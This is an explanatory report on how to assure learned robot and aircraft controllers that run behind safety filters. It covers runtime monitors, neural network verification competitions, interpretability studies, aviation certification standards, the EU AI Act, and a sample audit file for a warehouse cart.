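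Another approach is to check the assumptions while the machine runs. A monitor on the cart could compare each predicted position with the measured one and stop the cart if they differ by more than the assumed bound. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies this idea to Autoware, which is self-driving software. It proves safety and progress for a simplified model, then uses a monitor to check whether the real software's behaviour stays close enough to the model for the proof to apply. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that verifies a learned certificate only in the regions the machine encounters, without access to the controller.

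Monitors also make errors, and false alarms can add up over repeated tests, just as wrongly admitted actions can when a controller keeps retrying. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) presents a method that limits the chance of a false alarm over a whole episode, no matter when the monitor stops. This limit doesn't cover missed alarms. A monitor that uses the same sensors as the filter also can't reliably tell apart two states that look alike to those sensors, because its chances of a missed alarm and a false alarm must add up to at least 1 minus the distinguishability of the two states.

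An alarm also has to come early enough for the machine to respond. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers specify the signal and threshold used to monitor each premise, what the machine must do if the premise fails, and the deadline for doing it. It also recommends watching for gradual decline, such as a filter intervening more and more often. Some premises can't be monitored, though. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that not every verified property can be checked directly while the machine runs.

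### Which premises an outsider can check

Timing and actuator strength are the easiest to check. An auditor can run the filter on the machine's own computer, record the longest time it takes, and compare that with the time between control steps. A brake test shows whether the machine can slow down as fast as the proof requires, but the auditor has to repeat the test as parts wear.

The operator's logs aren't enough to check the state estimate, because they usually record the machine's estimated position, not its true one. A log of the four-legged robot's estimated positions could show it passing safely beside an obstacle that it had hit. Rober and colleagues could measure the error only because they had a separate motion-capture system. An auditor also needs an independent measurement, and that measurement supports the error bound only in conditions like those of the test.

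The auditor can test the model by giving the machine known commands and comparing its motion with the model's predictions. The commands should include the ones the filter and backup use in emergencies, because normal operation may contain few of them. If the certificate is learned, the auditor should also ask whether the proof covers the machine's equations or a network's approximation of them, and who measured the difference between the two.

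The rule is usually the easiest premise to read, and an outsider can criticize it without knowing anything about the controller. Warehouse workers could point out that people walk on the cart's track, and auditors can compare the rule with accident reports from similar machines. But no measurement can show that the rule covers every harm, and a better sensor or a stronger proof won't add any that are missing.

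## How far an opaque controller can be read or verified directly

If the safety rule leaves out a harm, or one of the proof's premises fails, the outcome depends on the base controller, so an auditor has reason to examine that controller directly. One method is verification, which proves that a network's outputs have a stated property for every input in a stated range. Another is interpretation, which explains how the network computes its outputs.

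A very small network for the cart shows the difference. Its output is

u = ReLU(9 − x) − ReLU(5 − x),

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network drives the cart at 4 metres per second as far as x = 5, then slows it towards the loading bay at x = 9. Engineers can prove that u never exceeds the barrier filter's limit of 10 − x anywhere between 0 and 10, so the filter would never correct this controller. They could do this without noticing that the cart heads for the bay. Someone who worked out that the network steers for the bay would understand it better, but would not yet have a proof about every position on the track.

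### Why exact verification is hard

Each ReLU in a network is either active and passes its input on, or inactive and outputs 0. For any fixed combination of active and inactive ReLUs, the network is a linear formula, which a computer can check quickly. The cart's network has two ReLUs, so it has at most four combinations. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a solver may have to try every combination, and that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. With 300 ReLUs, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

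*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding exactly whether any input in a given range produces a forbidden output is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but no known method can always decide quickly whether one exists. Such a method would also solve a huge class of other hard problems quickly.

The problem is this hard because ReLU networks can represent logic puzzles. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe test networks built from puzzles called 3-SAT formulas in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each puzzle asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". If 1 means true and 0 means false, ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. A network can use one such ReLU per clause to count the false clauses, and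 a few more to detect inputs other than 0 and 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input of 0s and 1s gives a count of zero, so a verifier that was fast on all ReLU networks could also solve all these puzzles quickly.

This result is about the worst case, and many networks are easier to verify. Modern tools first compute rough bounds on the output and split the problem into smaller pieces only where the bounds are too loose. Over the whole track from 0 to 10, the first ReLU in the cart's network is at most 9 and the second is at least 0, so the simplest bound allows a velocity of 9. That exceeds the limit near the wall, so the proof fails. If the tool splits the track into one-metre pieces, the same calculation succeeds on all ten. Between 4 and 5, for example, the bound on the velocity is 5, and the limit is never below 5.

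### What tools can prove about a network alone

The competition that Ladner and colleagues report on took place in July 2026. It measured how many questions each tool could settle within a time limit. The test networks varied greatly in size:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller with a stability certificate | 275 | 6 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
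| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Each ACAS Xu question had a limit of about two minutes. In the original study, some of the ACAS Xu checks took days and some never finished.

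The 94 per cent success rate may not extend to the questions an auditor might ask, because many of the questions about large networks concern small changes to one image. The safety certificates are closer to what an auditor of a controller needs, since their properties must hold throughout a bounded state space, but the networks involved are tiny. The difficulty also depends on how a network is built. One set of tests includes networks rewritten to make the property harder to prove while keeping their outputs the same.

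The tools also make mistakes. The organisers counted one answer from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, 94 from the fourth-placed tool, and 955 from an early prototype. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a network on real hardware can behave slightly differently near the edge of a property. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program could check.

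### A collision-avoidance network that failed to turn away

Verification can find faults in a controller, but only if someone checks the situations where they occur. *Verifying an Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Marabou* (Liu, Cofer and Osipychev, 2023) examined a Boeing network that chooses manoeuvres to avoid another aircraft. Marabou is a verification tool that turns each question about a network into a search for an input that satisfies a set of constraints.

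*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) summarises two of the results. When the two aircraft flew in the same direction and were less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned its own aircraft away, as the engineers expected. But when the other aircraft was approaching and already at the minimum distance, the network did not turn away.

Cofer points out that code coverage, the usual measure of how thoroughly tests exercise a program, doesn't help find unintended behaviour in a neural network, because testers can easily reach 100 per cent coverage without detecting it. A verification tool checks all the inputs in a region, but an engineer still has to choose the region and define what counts as a fault.

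The result also concerns a single decision by the network, so it doesn't establish that the aircraft would collide.

### Networks in closed loop

A safety proof for a whole flight has to cover both the network's outputs and the aircraft's motion. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) did this for networks inspired by ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems. They used verification tools to bound the networks' advice, then calculated every way an encounter could develop. They proved some of the networks safe under assumed limits on how the aircraft move, but found potentially unsafe encounters when they relaxed those limits.

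The tool starts with a set of possible states, bounds the network's outputs over that set, and computes every state the machine could reach before the next decision. It then repeats the calculation with those reachable states as the new starting set.

Small errors can grow quickly in this process. Suppose the cart starts between 5 and 6, and the small network sets its velocity once a second. From any of those positions, the cart moves to exactly 9 and stops. A tool that bounds position and velocity separately calculates a velocity between 3 and 4, and so a next position between 8 and 10. One second later, its calculated range is 8 to 11, which includes positions beyond the wall. The controller is safe, but the tool can't prove it because it ignores how velocity depends on position. Better tools track such dependencies, which takes more computation.

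*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 closed-loop tasks. Each network had at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The longest that any tool proved a property would hold from all the required starting states was 20 seconds.

In one task, no tool managed to show that a docking spacecraft obeys a speed limit for 40 seconds. The task resembles the one Hamilton and colleagues used to train many of their agents. Simulations suggested that the controller was correct, but the computed range of possible states grew too large to prove it. A tool called JuliaReach proved the property only after the researchers halved the range of starting velocities in each direction.

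The choice of tool can matter as much as the task. One tool proved in 33 seconds that a simulated drone with 12 state variables reaches a target height and stays near it within a 5-second run. Another divided the starting states into 1,024 groups and took nearly an hour to prove the same property. A third, JuliaReach, could prove it only for a much smaller set of starting states.

Whether a controller passes verification can also depend on assumptions about timing. Three tools proved that a controller moves a pendulum into the required range on time if it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool, which modeled the updates as continuous, found a run in which the same controller failed.

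The tasks were the same as in 2025, and Sasaki and colleagues report essentially the same results, with some gains in speed. Progress may become faster as AI systems help write the tools. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second in the competition for networks alone.

### Finding plans inside a Sokoban agent

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal computations. Researchers look for patterns of activity that correspond to something a person can name, then change those patterns to see whether the network's behaviour changes as expected.

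*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed studies of a learned policy. It examines whether an agent learned to plan without being given a planning procedure or a model of the game. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. Planning ahead helps because a bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

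The researchers guessed that the agent might represent two facts about each square: the direction from which it will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. To test this, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity, on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 new ones. These probes were far more accurate than similar probes that were given only the board, which suggests that the agent computes this information itself.

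The probes' readings across the whole board formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a route that would not work. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the readings predicted its later actions more accurately.

A probe can read information that the network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also changed the agent's internal activity. They made 200 puzzles with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers added patterns from the probes that meant "never" along the short route, and a pattern that pointed towards the long one. The intervention counted as a success if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route:

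| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe pattern | Agent's route, random pattern | Box's route, probe pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe patterns worked much better than random ones of similar strength, which is good evidence that the agent uses these representations to choose its route. An observer with access to them could often predict where a box would go before the agent moved it, a kind of outcome that a safety filter does not determine. But Sokoban has a small grid and exact rules, and the researchers could guess in advance which facts would matter. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another game and another type of network, but they did not establish whether agents learn to plan more generally.

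### Changing a robot's speed from inside the network

Vision-language-action models are much larger. They take camera images and a written instruction and output robot commands. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it to imitate robot demonstrations.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied two of these models, OpenVLA and π0. Part of each layer computes a weighted sum

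Σ fᵢ(x) wᵢ,

where the vectors wᵢ are fixed after training and the weights fᵢ(x) depend on the input. The researchers interpreted each vector by listing the words it makes most likely. They grouped vectors associated with words such as "fast" or "slow", then fixed the weights of one group at a chosen value while the model ran.

They tested OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, on ten simulated tasks with ten runs of each. The robot arm moved 27.73 per cent further on average with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones. The effect ranged from slightly negative to large across settings.

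They then tested a 3-billion-parameter version of π0 on a real robot arm. The "low" group produced the lowest movements and the "slow" group the slowest, but "high" and "fast" gave much the same results as no intervention. In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unmodified model's commands, while the researchers recorded what the modified versions would have commanded. The results show that some internal features affect the robot's commands, but they fall far short of fully explaining how the model chooses those commands.

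More recent studies try to locate where in a model a failure begins. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that probes could recover a model's grounding, the link between words and objects, with over 99 per cent accuracy, and concludes that the failure began later, where the model produces actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines how two newer models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, respond when the wording of instructions changes. It uses activation patching, among other methods, in which researchers copy internal activity from one run into another to see which parts of the network affect the output.

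### What an explanation can miss

An explanation can fit the data without describing the mechanism. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that most of its probes made accurate predictions, but only the one for box directions strongly affected the agent's actions when researchers used it to intervene. The probe for the agent's own direction had a mild effect. Bush and colleagues had much more success with the agent's direction, but they measured whether the agent took a different route through specially designed puzzles, not whether its individual actions changed. Researchers who claim that a feature "controls" behaviour therefore need to say which behaviour they tested and how.

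Simplified copies of a network's activity can also mislead. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* cites a study of five robot models in which averaging the activity across input positions destroyed information the models needed to act, even though the simplified version still scored highly for reproducing the original accurately.

Researchers may also miss features. Bush and colleagues tested for facts they had thought of, and Häon and colleagues could interpret only vectors whose words formed a recognisable pattern. Neither method can show that a controller has no other feature that would cause harm in a rare situation. Suppose a network slows the cart near the wall but speeds it up when a particular warning light is on. Researchers could correctly explain the slowing and never discover the effect of the light. A verification tool could rule out such an effect, but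 only if the light is among the inputs and an engineer has written a property that covers it.

Explanations can go out of date when engineers retrain a controller. Häon and colleagues found that the meaning of a vector can shift between models, between tasks and over time. Their groups of vectors could also combine different behaviours, such as "slow and careful" and "slow and stuck". When they compared π0 before and after further training on robot data, the parts that represent actions changed most, while the parts that represent words changed only modestly. So some findings may still hold after retraining, but an auditor would have to check which ones. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* notes that analysing each model separately gives each its own set of features, which makes models hard to compare.

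Proofs are easier to redo than explanations when a controller is updated. If the property stays the same, engineers can rerun the verification tool after each update, while an explanation may need new experiments and human judgments.

### Whether a filter makes the task easier or harder

A filter can make the task easier because it keeps the machine inside the safe set. If the cart can never reach x = 12, nobody needs to check what its controller would do there. Results with smaller starting sets suggest this could help verification a great deal. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the tool CORA succeeded after researchers reduced the range of each of the four state variables to 40 per cent, which left about 2.6 per cent of the original volume of starting states.

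Action aliasing means that the filter can turn different proposals into the same action, so an auditor who wants to predict the filtered cart doesn't need to explain why the network proposed 50 rather than 5 at x = 8.

In simple cases, a tool can even treat the controller and filter as one network. The cart's barrier filter executes the smaller of u and 10 − x, which equals

10 − x − ReLU(10 − x − u).

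This adds a single ReLU to the controller. Similarly, the safety certificates in the 2026 competition combine the machine's motion, the constraints and the control policy in one network. Filters that solve an optimisation problem at every step can be much harder to include.

But these savings depend on the filter working. For an auditor studying what happens when the filter misses a check or a sensor gives the wrong position, the states outside the safe set matter most, and the filter hasn't made them easier to analyse.

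Training behind a filter can also make the controller harder to interpret. Bush and colleagues trained their Sokoban probes to predict what the agent would later do, but a filtered robot's later behaviour depends on both the controller and the filter. A probe that predicts a stop at the wall might have found a representation of the controller's own plan to stop, or of the filter stopping it. To tell which, researchers would need to train separate probes for proposed and executed actions, and repeat the interventions with the filter off.

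Training can also make a controller easier to verify. Sasaki and colleagues describe two controllers for a robot that has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. One was trained in the standard way, and the other was trained on whole sets of possible states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2 seconds to verify the second. This doesn't establish whether training behind a filter would have the same effect. An experiment could test that by training controllers with and without a filter on the same task, then comparing how long the proofs take and how well internal interventions work.

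### Results that would favour each side

The case for examining controllers directly would be much stronger if a tool could prove that a robot running a network as large as those in current robots completes its task from every state in a useful region. The networks in the closed-loop competition are far smaller, with at most about a thousand neurons, while OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters. Even the largest network in the competition for networks alone is about fifty times smaller than OpenVLA.

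A good test of interpretability would be to hide faults in a set of controllers and have two teams predict where each controller would fail in new conditions. One team could examine the networks' internal activity, while the other could only query the controllers and test them with the safety filter off. If the first team did clearly better, and its methods still worked after retraining, auditors would have good reason to ask for access to the networks' internals.

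If the second team did just as well, auditors could leave the controller opaque and spend their effort on queries and tests. The case for doing so would also be stronger if closed-loop proofs stayed limited to small networks while engineers built larger ones.

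## What certifiers accept as evidence for a filtered controller

Airworthiness authorities have to decide whether an aircraft with a learned controller and a safety filter is safe enough to fly before researchers agree on how to interpret neural networks. They also have to decide how much of the evidence may concern the filter alone. Auto GCAS, the ground-collision avoidance system, is a precedent because it supervises a human pilot, whose decision-making nobody can inspect.

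### Auto GCAS and the pilot

The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to F-16s in 2014, and the system has since saved more than ten pilots. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions with the ground third. It therefore takes over only when the predicted path of its recovery manoeuvre comes too close to the ground, so a pilot flying low on purpose keeps control.

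Auto GCAS doesn't depend on the pilot's reasoning, so it is a good precedent for accepting a controller without examining how it makes decisions. It is a weaker precedent for accepting one without testing it. Air forces examine pilots' health, train them for years and test them in flight, and they don't accept a pilot who can't fly safely just because the aircraft has Auto GCAS. The nearest equivalent to those flight tests for a neural network is the filter-off test.

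Pilots also rarely need the system, while a network trained behind a filter may need correcting all the time. Suppose a filter fails once in every 10,000 times it has to act, and the failures are independent. If a pilot needs it once in 1,000 flight hours, it fails about once every 10 million hours. If a network needs it every second, it fails about once every three hours. To judge the filter's reliability, an authority therefore needs to know at least how often the base controller depends on it.

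### The ASTM standard for run-time assurance

The standards organisation ASTM International has published general rules for aircraft systems of this kind in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021). The standard is mainly for drones but may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft. ASTM still listed it as the active edition in March 2026.

Aviation authorities traditionally rely on design-time assurance, in which developers document how they specified, built and tested each component. The standard's alternative for components that can't meet those requirements is run-time assurance, which checks the system while it operates. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020), a report for NASA, had already discussed this alternative.

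ASTM calls the component that lacks the usual evidence the complex function. It can be a neural network, but a human can also fill this role. Four other components surround it:

- The input manager checks incoming data for consistency and passes on data that the other components can trust.
- The safety monitor watches the complex function, its effect on the aircraft, or both, and decides when to disengage it.
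- The switch sends the aircraft the output of whichever source the monitor has selected.
- The recovery function produces commands intended to keep the aircraft in a safe state.

These four must be "assured", meaning that developers have enough evidence to show an acceptable level of rigour. A safety assessment sets that level for each aircraft and use.

The designers of the run-time assurance system set bounds in advance, and the standard also counts any violation of them as a failure of that system, even if the complex function issued the bad command. The system covers only conditions where the monitor can detect the danger and the recovery function can deal with it. If the cart's monitor works everywhere but its brakes are strong enough only on a dry track, the system covers only the dry track.

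The requirements for the complex function are much lighter. According to ASTM, it can be a commercial product whose source code is unavailable, such as a component from the car industry. Developers can also upgrade it after certification with minimal changes to the approval. An authority that accepts this approach can't expect to read the controller's code, and the version it approved may no longer be in use.

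The opening section of the 2017 edition advised manufacturers to design and test the complex function to perform as intended, and noted that repeated recoveries during one mission might mean it was performing badly. The 2021 edition removed this advice from the opening section, according to ASTM's comparison of the two editions. The advice is still good, because a controller that constantly triggers recoveries gives the filter more chances to fail.

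The standard fits Simplex better than it fits a barrier filter, which changes a command instead of choosing between two sources. It also doesn't cover hardware and software integration, which developers have to address separately. Following the standard doesn't guarantee approval, because an aviation authority still has to accept the evidence.

### Arguing a neural network through the military criteria

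*Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) examines how a neural network with a barrier filter could meet the US military's airworthiness criteria, which are set out in the handbook MIL-HDBK-516C. Kerianne Hobbs, one of the researchers, also led the survey that recommends filters for safety-critical machines.

The handbook assumes that engineers can verify the controller directly. Its reasoning has the form

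verified controller + verified vehicle → safe aircraft.

With a filter, this becomes

simpler checks on the controller + verified filter + simpler checks on the vehicle → safe aircraft.

The second form still includes the controller in the argument, but the filter reduces what engineers have to verify about the network.

The researchers went through Sections 14 and 15 of the handbook, which cover system safety and software. They looked for criteria that a complex network could not easily meet by the usual methods, and found two:

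| Criterion | What it asks for | What the filter contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 14.3.3 | An evaluation showing that the software doesn't contribute to hazards | A partial answer, limited to hazards that the filter's constraints prevent |
| 15.2.3 | A plan for verifying every function of the system | An alternative way to verify that the control function keeps the aircraft within its safety constraints |

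The limit on the first criterion matters most. For example, a filter that keeps an aircraft away from other aircraft and inside a permitted area provides no evidence that the network won't waste fuel. If wasting fuel can cause harm, engineers must add another constraint or provide other evidence about the network. The network must also meet the other relevant criteria in the two sections by the usual methods.

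For the two difficult criteria, Rowanhill and colleagues wrote an assurance argument, a tree of claims in which each claim rests on more specific claims or on evidence. The top claim is that the combined system stays safe even when the network proposes an unsafe command. The claims below it are that every command passes through the filter, that the filter outputs only commands that satisfy the constraints, and that it can compute them in time. Engineers must also show that the filter can satisfy all its constraints at once, which the cart's filter could not do when one rule forbade hitting the wall and another required gentle braking.

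The argument needs 51 pieces of evidence. The largest category is mathematical analysis, such as proofs and equations, and the rest includes simulations, expert reviews and checks of the software tools. A proven filter still depends on many judgments that no proof can check. For example, engineers support the limits on outside disturbances such as wind with a table of the limits, a review of standards and literature, and an expert's review.

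In the researchers' design, the recorder is the only component that isn't classified as safety-critical. That makes sense for flight safety, because a failed recorder doesn't cause a crash. But an auditor who wants to learn about the network may depend on the recorder, and the classification gives engineers less reason to ensure its records are complete.

The study proposes an approach to certification and doesn't report that an authority accepted it. Rowanhill and colleagues say regulators and other experts must vet such arguments. They ran out of time to analyse other important parts of the handbook, including Sections 4 and 6, which deal with systems and control behaviour. Those sections might require more evidence about the network.

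Dayton Aerospace (2026) reports in *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* that a new edition of the handbook came out on 29 May 2026. The new edition reorganises the criteria and separates the checks needed before flight testing from those needed before operations. Anyone who uses the 2023 argument now has to match it to this edition.

The US Air Force may accept a filter but doesn't promise to. In *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), it tells the offices that manage its aircraft that learned functions typically don't meet all the software expectations in Section 15. The offices may have to develop special architectures and adapt the criteria, and the Air Force advises them to consult its specialists early.

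### What civil aviation regulators ask about the network

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for more evidence about the learned component than ASTM does. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) lists questions that authorities could put to applicants, including how the developers selected and labelled the training data, how they verified the model, and how operators will detect declining performance. Applicants can't answer any of these questions with a filter's proof. EASA also states that a machine-learning model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

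EASA's explainability requirements are less demanding than a rule that every controller be readable. Under its 2024 concept paper, engineers and investigators need information about how the system produces its results, both during development and after operations. Pilots and other users need suitable information while they are using the system. All of this information must be understandable, reliable and relevant, but the amount of detail depends on its purpose. A pilot may need to know within a second that the filter has taken over, while an investigator may need the controller's raw proposals from the previous minute.

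The concept paper also asks for data recording, both to monitor safety continuously and to support accident investigations. It accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box". In that case, they may have to reduce the remaining risk another way, and a safety filter is one obvious candidate.

EASA limits which opaque networks it will accept, even when developers have reduced the risk. Aviation authorities assign software an assurance level based on how serious a failure could be, with A the most demanding. For supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, EASA says it will initially accept only applications with no learned parts at level A or B.

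Aviation rules often let engineers assign a lower assurance level to one component if an independent component protects against its failure, so a filter at level A might allow a network at level C. EASA's paper forbids such reductions inside what it calls an AI/ML constituent, a group of components that includes the learned model and can include conventional software that processes its outputs. A filter in that group can't justify a lower level for the network. Developers have a better case when the filter is a separate system, even if the network is identical.

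The 2024 paper doesn't set requirements for reinforcement learning, which engineers use to train many of the controllers that need filters. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a new issue that adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, including operations without a human present. The consultation closed on 12 August.

EASA has also started to turn its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, from Avionics and Testing Innovations, describes this as a general framework, which a second proposal planned for 2026 is meant to apply to particular areas of aviation.

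The US Federal Aviation Administration published the first version of its roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. The roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which continues to change. The distinction matters less for a filter whose proof covers every controller. But tests of the base controller apply to the version tested, so they can quickly become outdated if the controller keeps learning.

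EASA makes an argument similar to the one for filters about AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. It suggests that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without such a check, the tool should meet requirements that match the risk. Whether this reasoning extends to a controller depends on what "fully" means. The cart's filter fully checks whether a command would take the cart past the wall, but not whether it would take the cart to the loading bay.

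### Records and human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires AI systems that it classifies as high-risk to record events automatically (Article 12), so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. It also requires that people can oversee these systems effectively (Article 14). Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system.

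These articles don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III;
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are, or are safety components of, products covered by the laws listed in Annex I.

Articles 12 and 14 don't apply directly to machines such as the cart, because the 2026 regulation moved machinery to a different part of Annex I. The European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as moving the protection rather than removing it. Civil aviation also has its own rules, and the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes them.

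A filter could affect whether a controller counts as high-risk. The European Union defines a safety component as one that serves to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. A learned filter for the cart clearly serves that purpose. The base controller only moves goods, and its manufacturer might argue that its failure endangers nobody because the filter would stop the cart. An authority might reply that this holds only if the filter works and its rule covers every danger. The manufacturer would then need the filter's safety case just to establish which requirements apply to the controller.

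Article 12 of the EU AI Act describes what logs are for but, for most systems, doesn't list the values they must contain. An operator might comply by logging only executed actions and alarms, but an auditor can't always use those to tell a safe controller from a dangerous one. The Commission could give auditors a fuller record by writing machinery requirements that also call for the controller's proposed actions before filtering, the state and the active constraint.

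Article 14 raises the question of whether a human's commands should pass through the filter. A stop button can bypass the cart's filter without weakening the guarantee that the cart won't hit the wall, because stopping is safe at every position the cart can reach, but a joystick can't, because the human could drive into the wall. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its designers have a harder choice. If the pilot can override the filter, it can't protect against every pilot error, but without an override the pilot may be unable to correct a filter that is acting on false data, as on Qantas Flight 72.

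### What a proof of the filter's software covers

All these approaches need evidence that the filter's software works. The strongest evidence is formal verification, a mathematical proof about the code that a computer can check. Such proofs have traditionally taken a lot of work. The proof of seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years.

Language models can now write some machine-checkable proofs, which reduces the human effort needed. Software proofs often cover security properties, such as the absence of memory errors that could crash a program.

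A filter needs proofs of this kind, because a crash could leave the machine unprotected. It also needs a proof that the code computes the right limit. If a programmer typed 12 − x instead of 10 − x, the cart's filter could be free of memory errors and still let the cart hit the wall. To catch that mistake, engineers have to state the correct limit in a form the computer can check and prove that the code enforces it.

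Even a complete proof of the code doesn't establish that the position sensor is accurate or that the brakes work. As proofs become easier to produce, auditors will spend more of their effort checking those assumptions. Easier proofs also make it more practical to verify each new version of the filter, so operators have less reason to keep using an old one. They help less with the base controller because its behaviour comes mainly from its trained parameters, and proving that the surrounding code never crashes doesn't explain why the network outputs a particular velocity.

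### An audit file for the cart

Suppose a warehouse wants to use a cart with a neural network that has learned to drive to the loading bay at x = 9. The filter acts once a second. Engineers assume that the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.2 metres, that the cart moves at most 10 per cent faster than commanded, and that a check is never more than 0.1 seconds late. The filter therefore allows a forward velocity only up to

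(9.8 − measured position) / 1.21.

The filter limits the commanded forward speed to (9.8 − measured position) / 1.21. The 9.8 allows for sensor error, and the 1.21 is 1.1 metres per second of actual speed for each metre per second commanded, multiplied by 1.1 seconds. At a measured position of 8 metres, the limit is about 1.49 metres per second. Above 9.8 metres, the filter allows no forward motion.

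The audit file could then contain these claims:

| Part | Claim | Evidence | Who can check it | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Under the stated assumptions, no permitted velocity takes the cart past x = 10 | The derivation of the limit | Anyone who can follow the algebra | A mistake in the derivation, or a change to the track or filter timing |
| Filter | The code enforces that limit | The source code and a machine-checked proof | A software auditor with a proof checker | A proof about the wrong property, or a different version installed on the cart |
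| Filter | The sensor, motor and timing errors stay within their bounds | Tests with an independent position measurement, and timing tests on the cart's computer | A test laboratory with access to the cart | Wear, a wet track, a new sensor or other untested conditions |
| Filter | The network can't bypass the filter | Wiring and software diagrams, and tests with deliberately unsafe proposals | An inspector with access to the cart | A new connection to the motor, or a maintenance mode that disables the filter |
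| Filter | The rule covers the serious dangers | A hazard analysis and accident reports from similar carts | Warehouse workers and safety inspectors | A danger outside the rule, such as people walking on the track |
| Composed controller | The cart never passes x = 10 | The first four claims, a safe starting position and independent position records | A safety auditor | The failure of any of those claims, or one recorded position beyond 10 |
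| Composed controller | The cart stops at the bay within 10 seconds in at least 99 per cent of trips | 300 independent trips with the filter on and no failures, which support the claim with 95 per cent confidence | The warehouse or an independent tester | Retraining, a changed filter, or different loads or starting positions |
| Base controller | The network needs correcting in at most one trip in 1,000 | 3,000 independent trips without an intervention, with raw proposals recorded | An auditor with the operator's logs | Retraining, different conditions or a faulty recorder |
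| Base controller | The network stays short of the wall without the filter in the tested conditions | Filter-off tests in a simulator | A tester with the network and simulator | Retraining, an inaccurate simulator or use outside the tested conditions |
| Base controller | The network slows down because it detects the wall | Experiments that change its internal activity and measure the effect on its proposals | Interpretability researchers with its parameters | Retraining, or evidence that another feature causes the slowing |

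Only the last claim requires someone to interpret the network. Nobody needs that claim to establish that the cart stays short of the wall, or to estimate how often it reaches the bay in the tested conditions. It would be more useful if the warehouse wanted to move the cart to a new track, where the network might fail because it had learned to slow down at a painted line instead of the wall.

If the operator retrains the network to make faster trips, the derivation, the code proof and the wiring checks remain valid, but the auditor has to repeat the tests of arrivals, interventions and filter-off behaviour. The sensor and motor tests may also need repeating, because the new network could drive at speeds or in places that the old tests barely covered. In that case, even the guarantee about the wall needs new evidence, though the auditor can collect it without inspecting the network.
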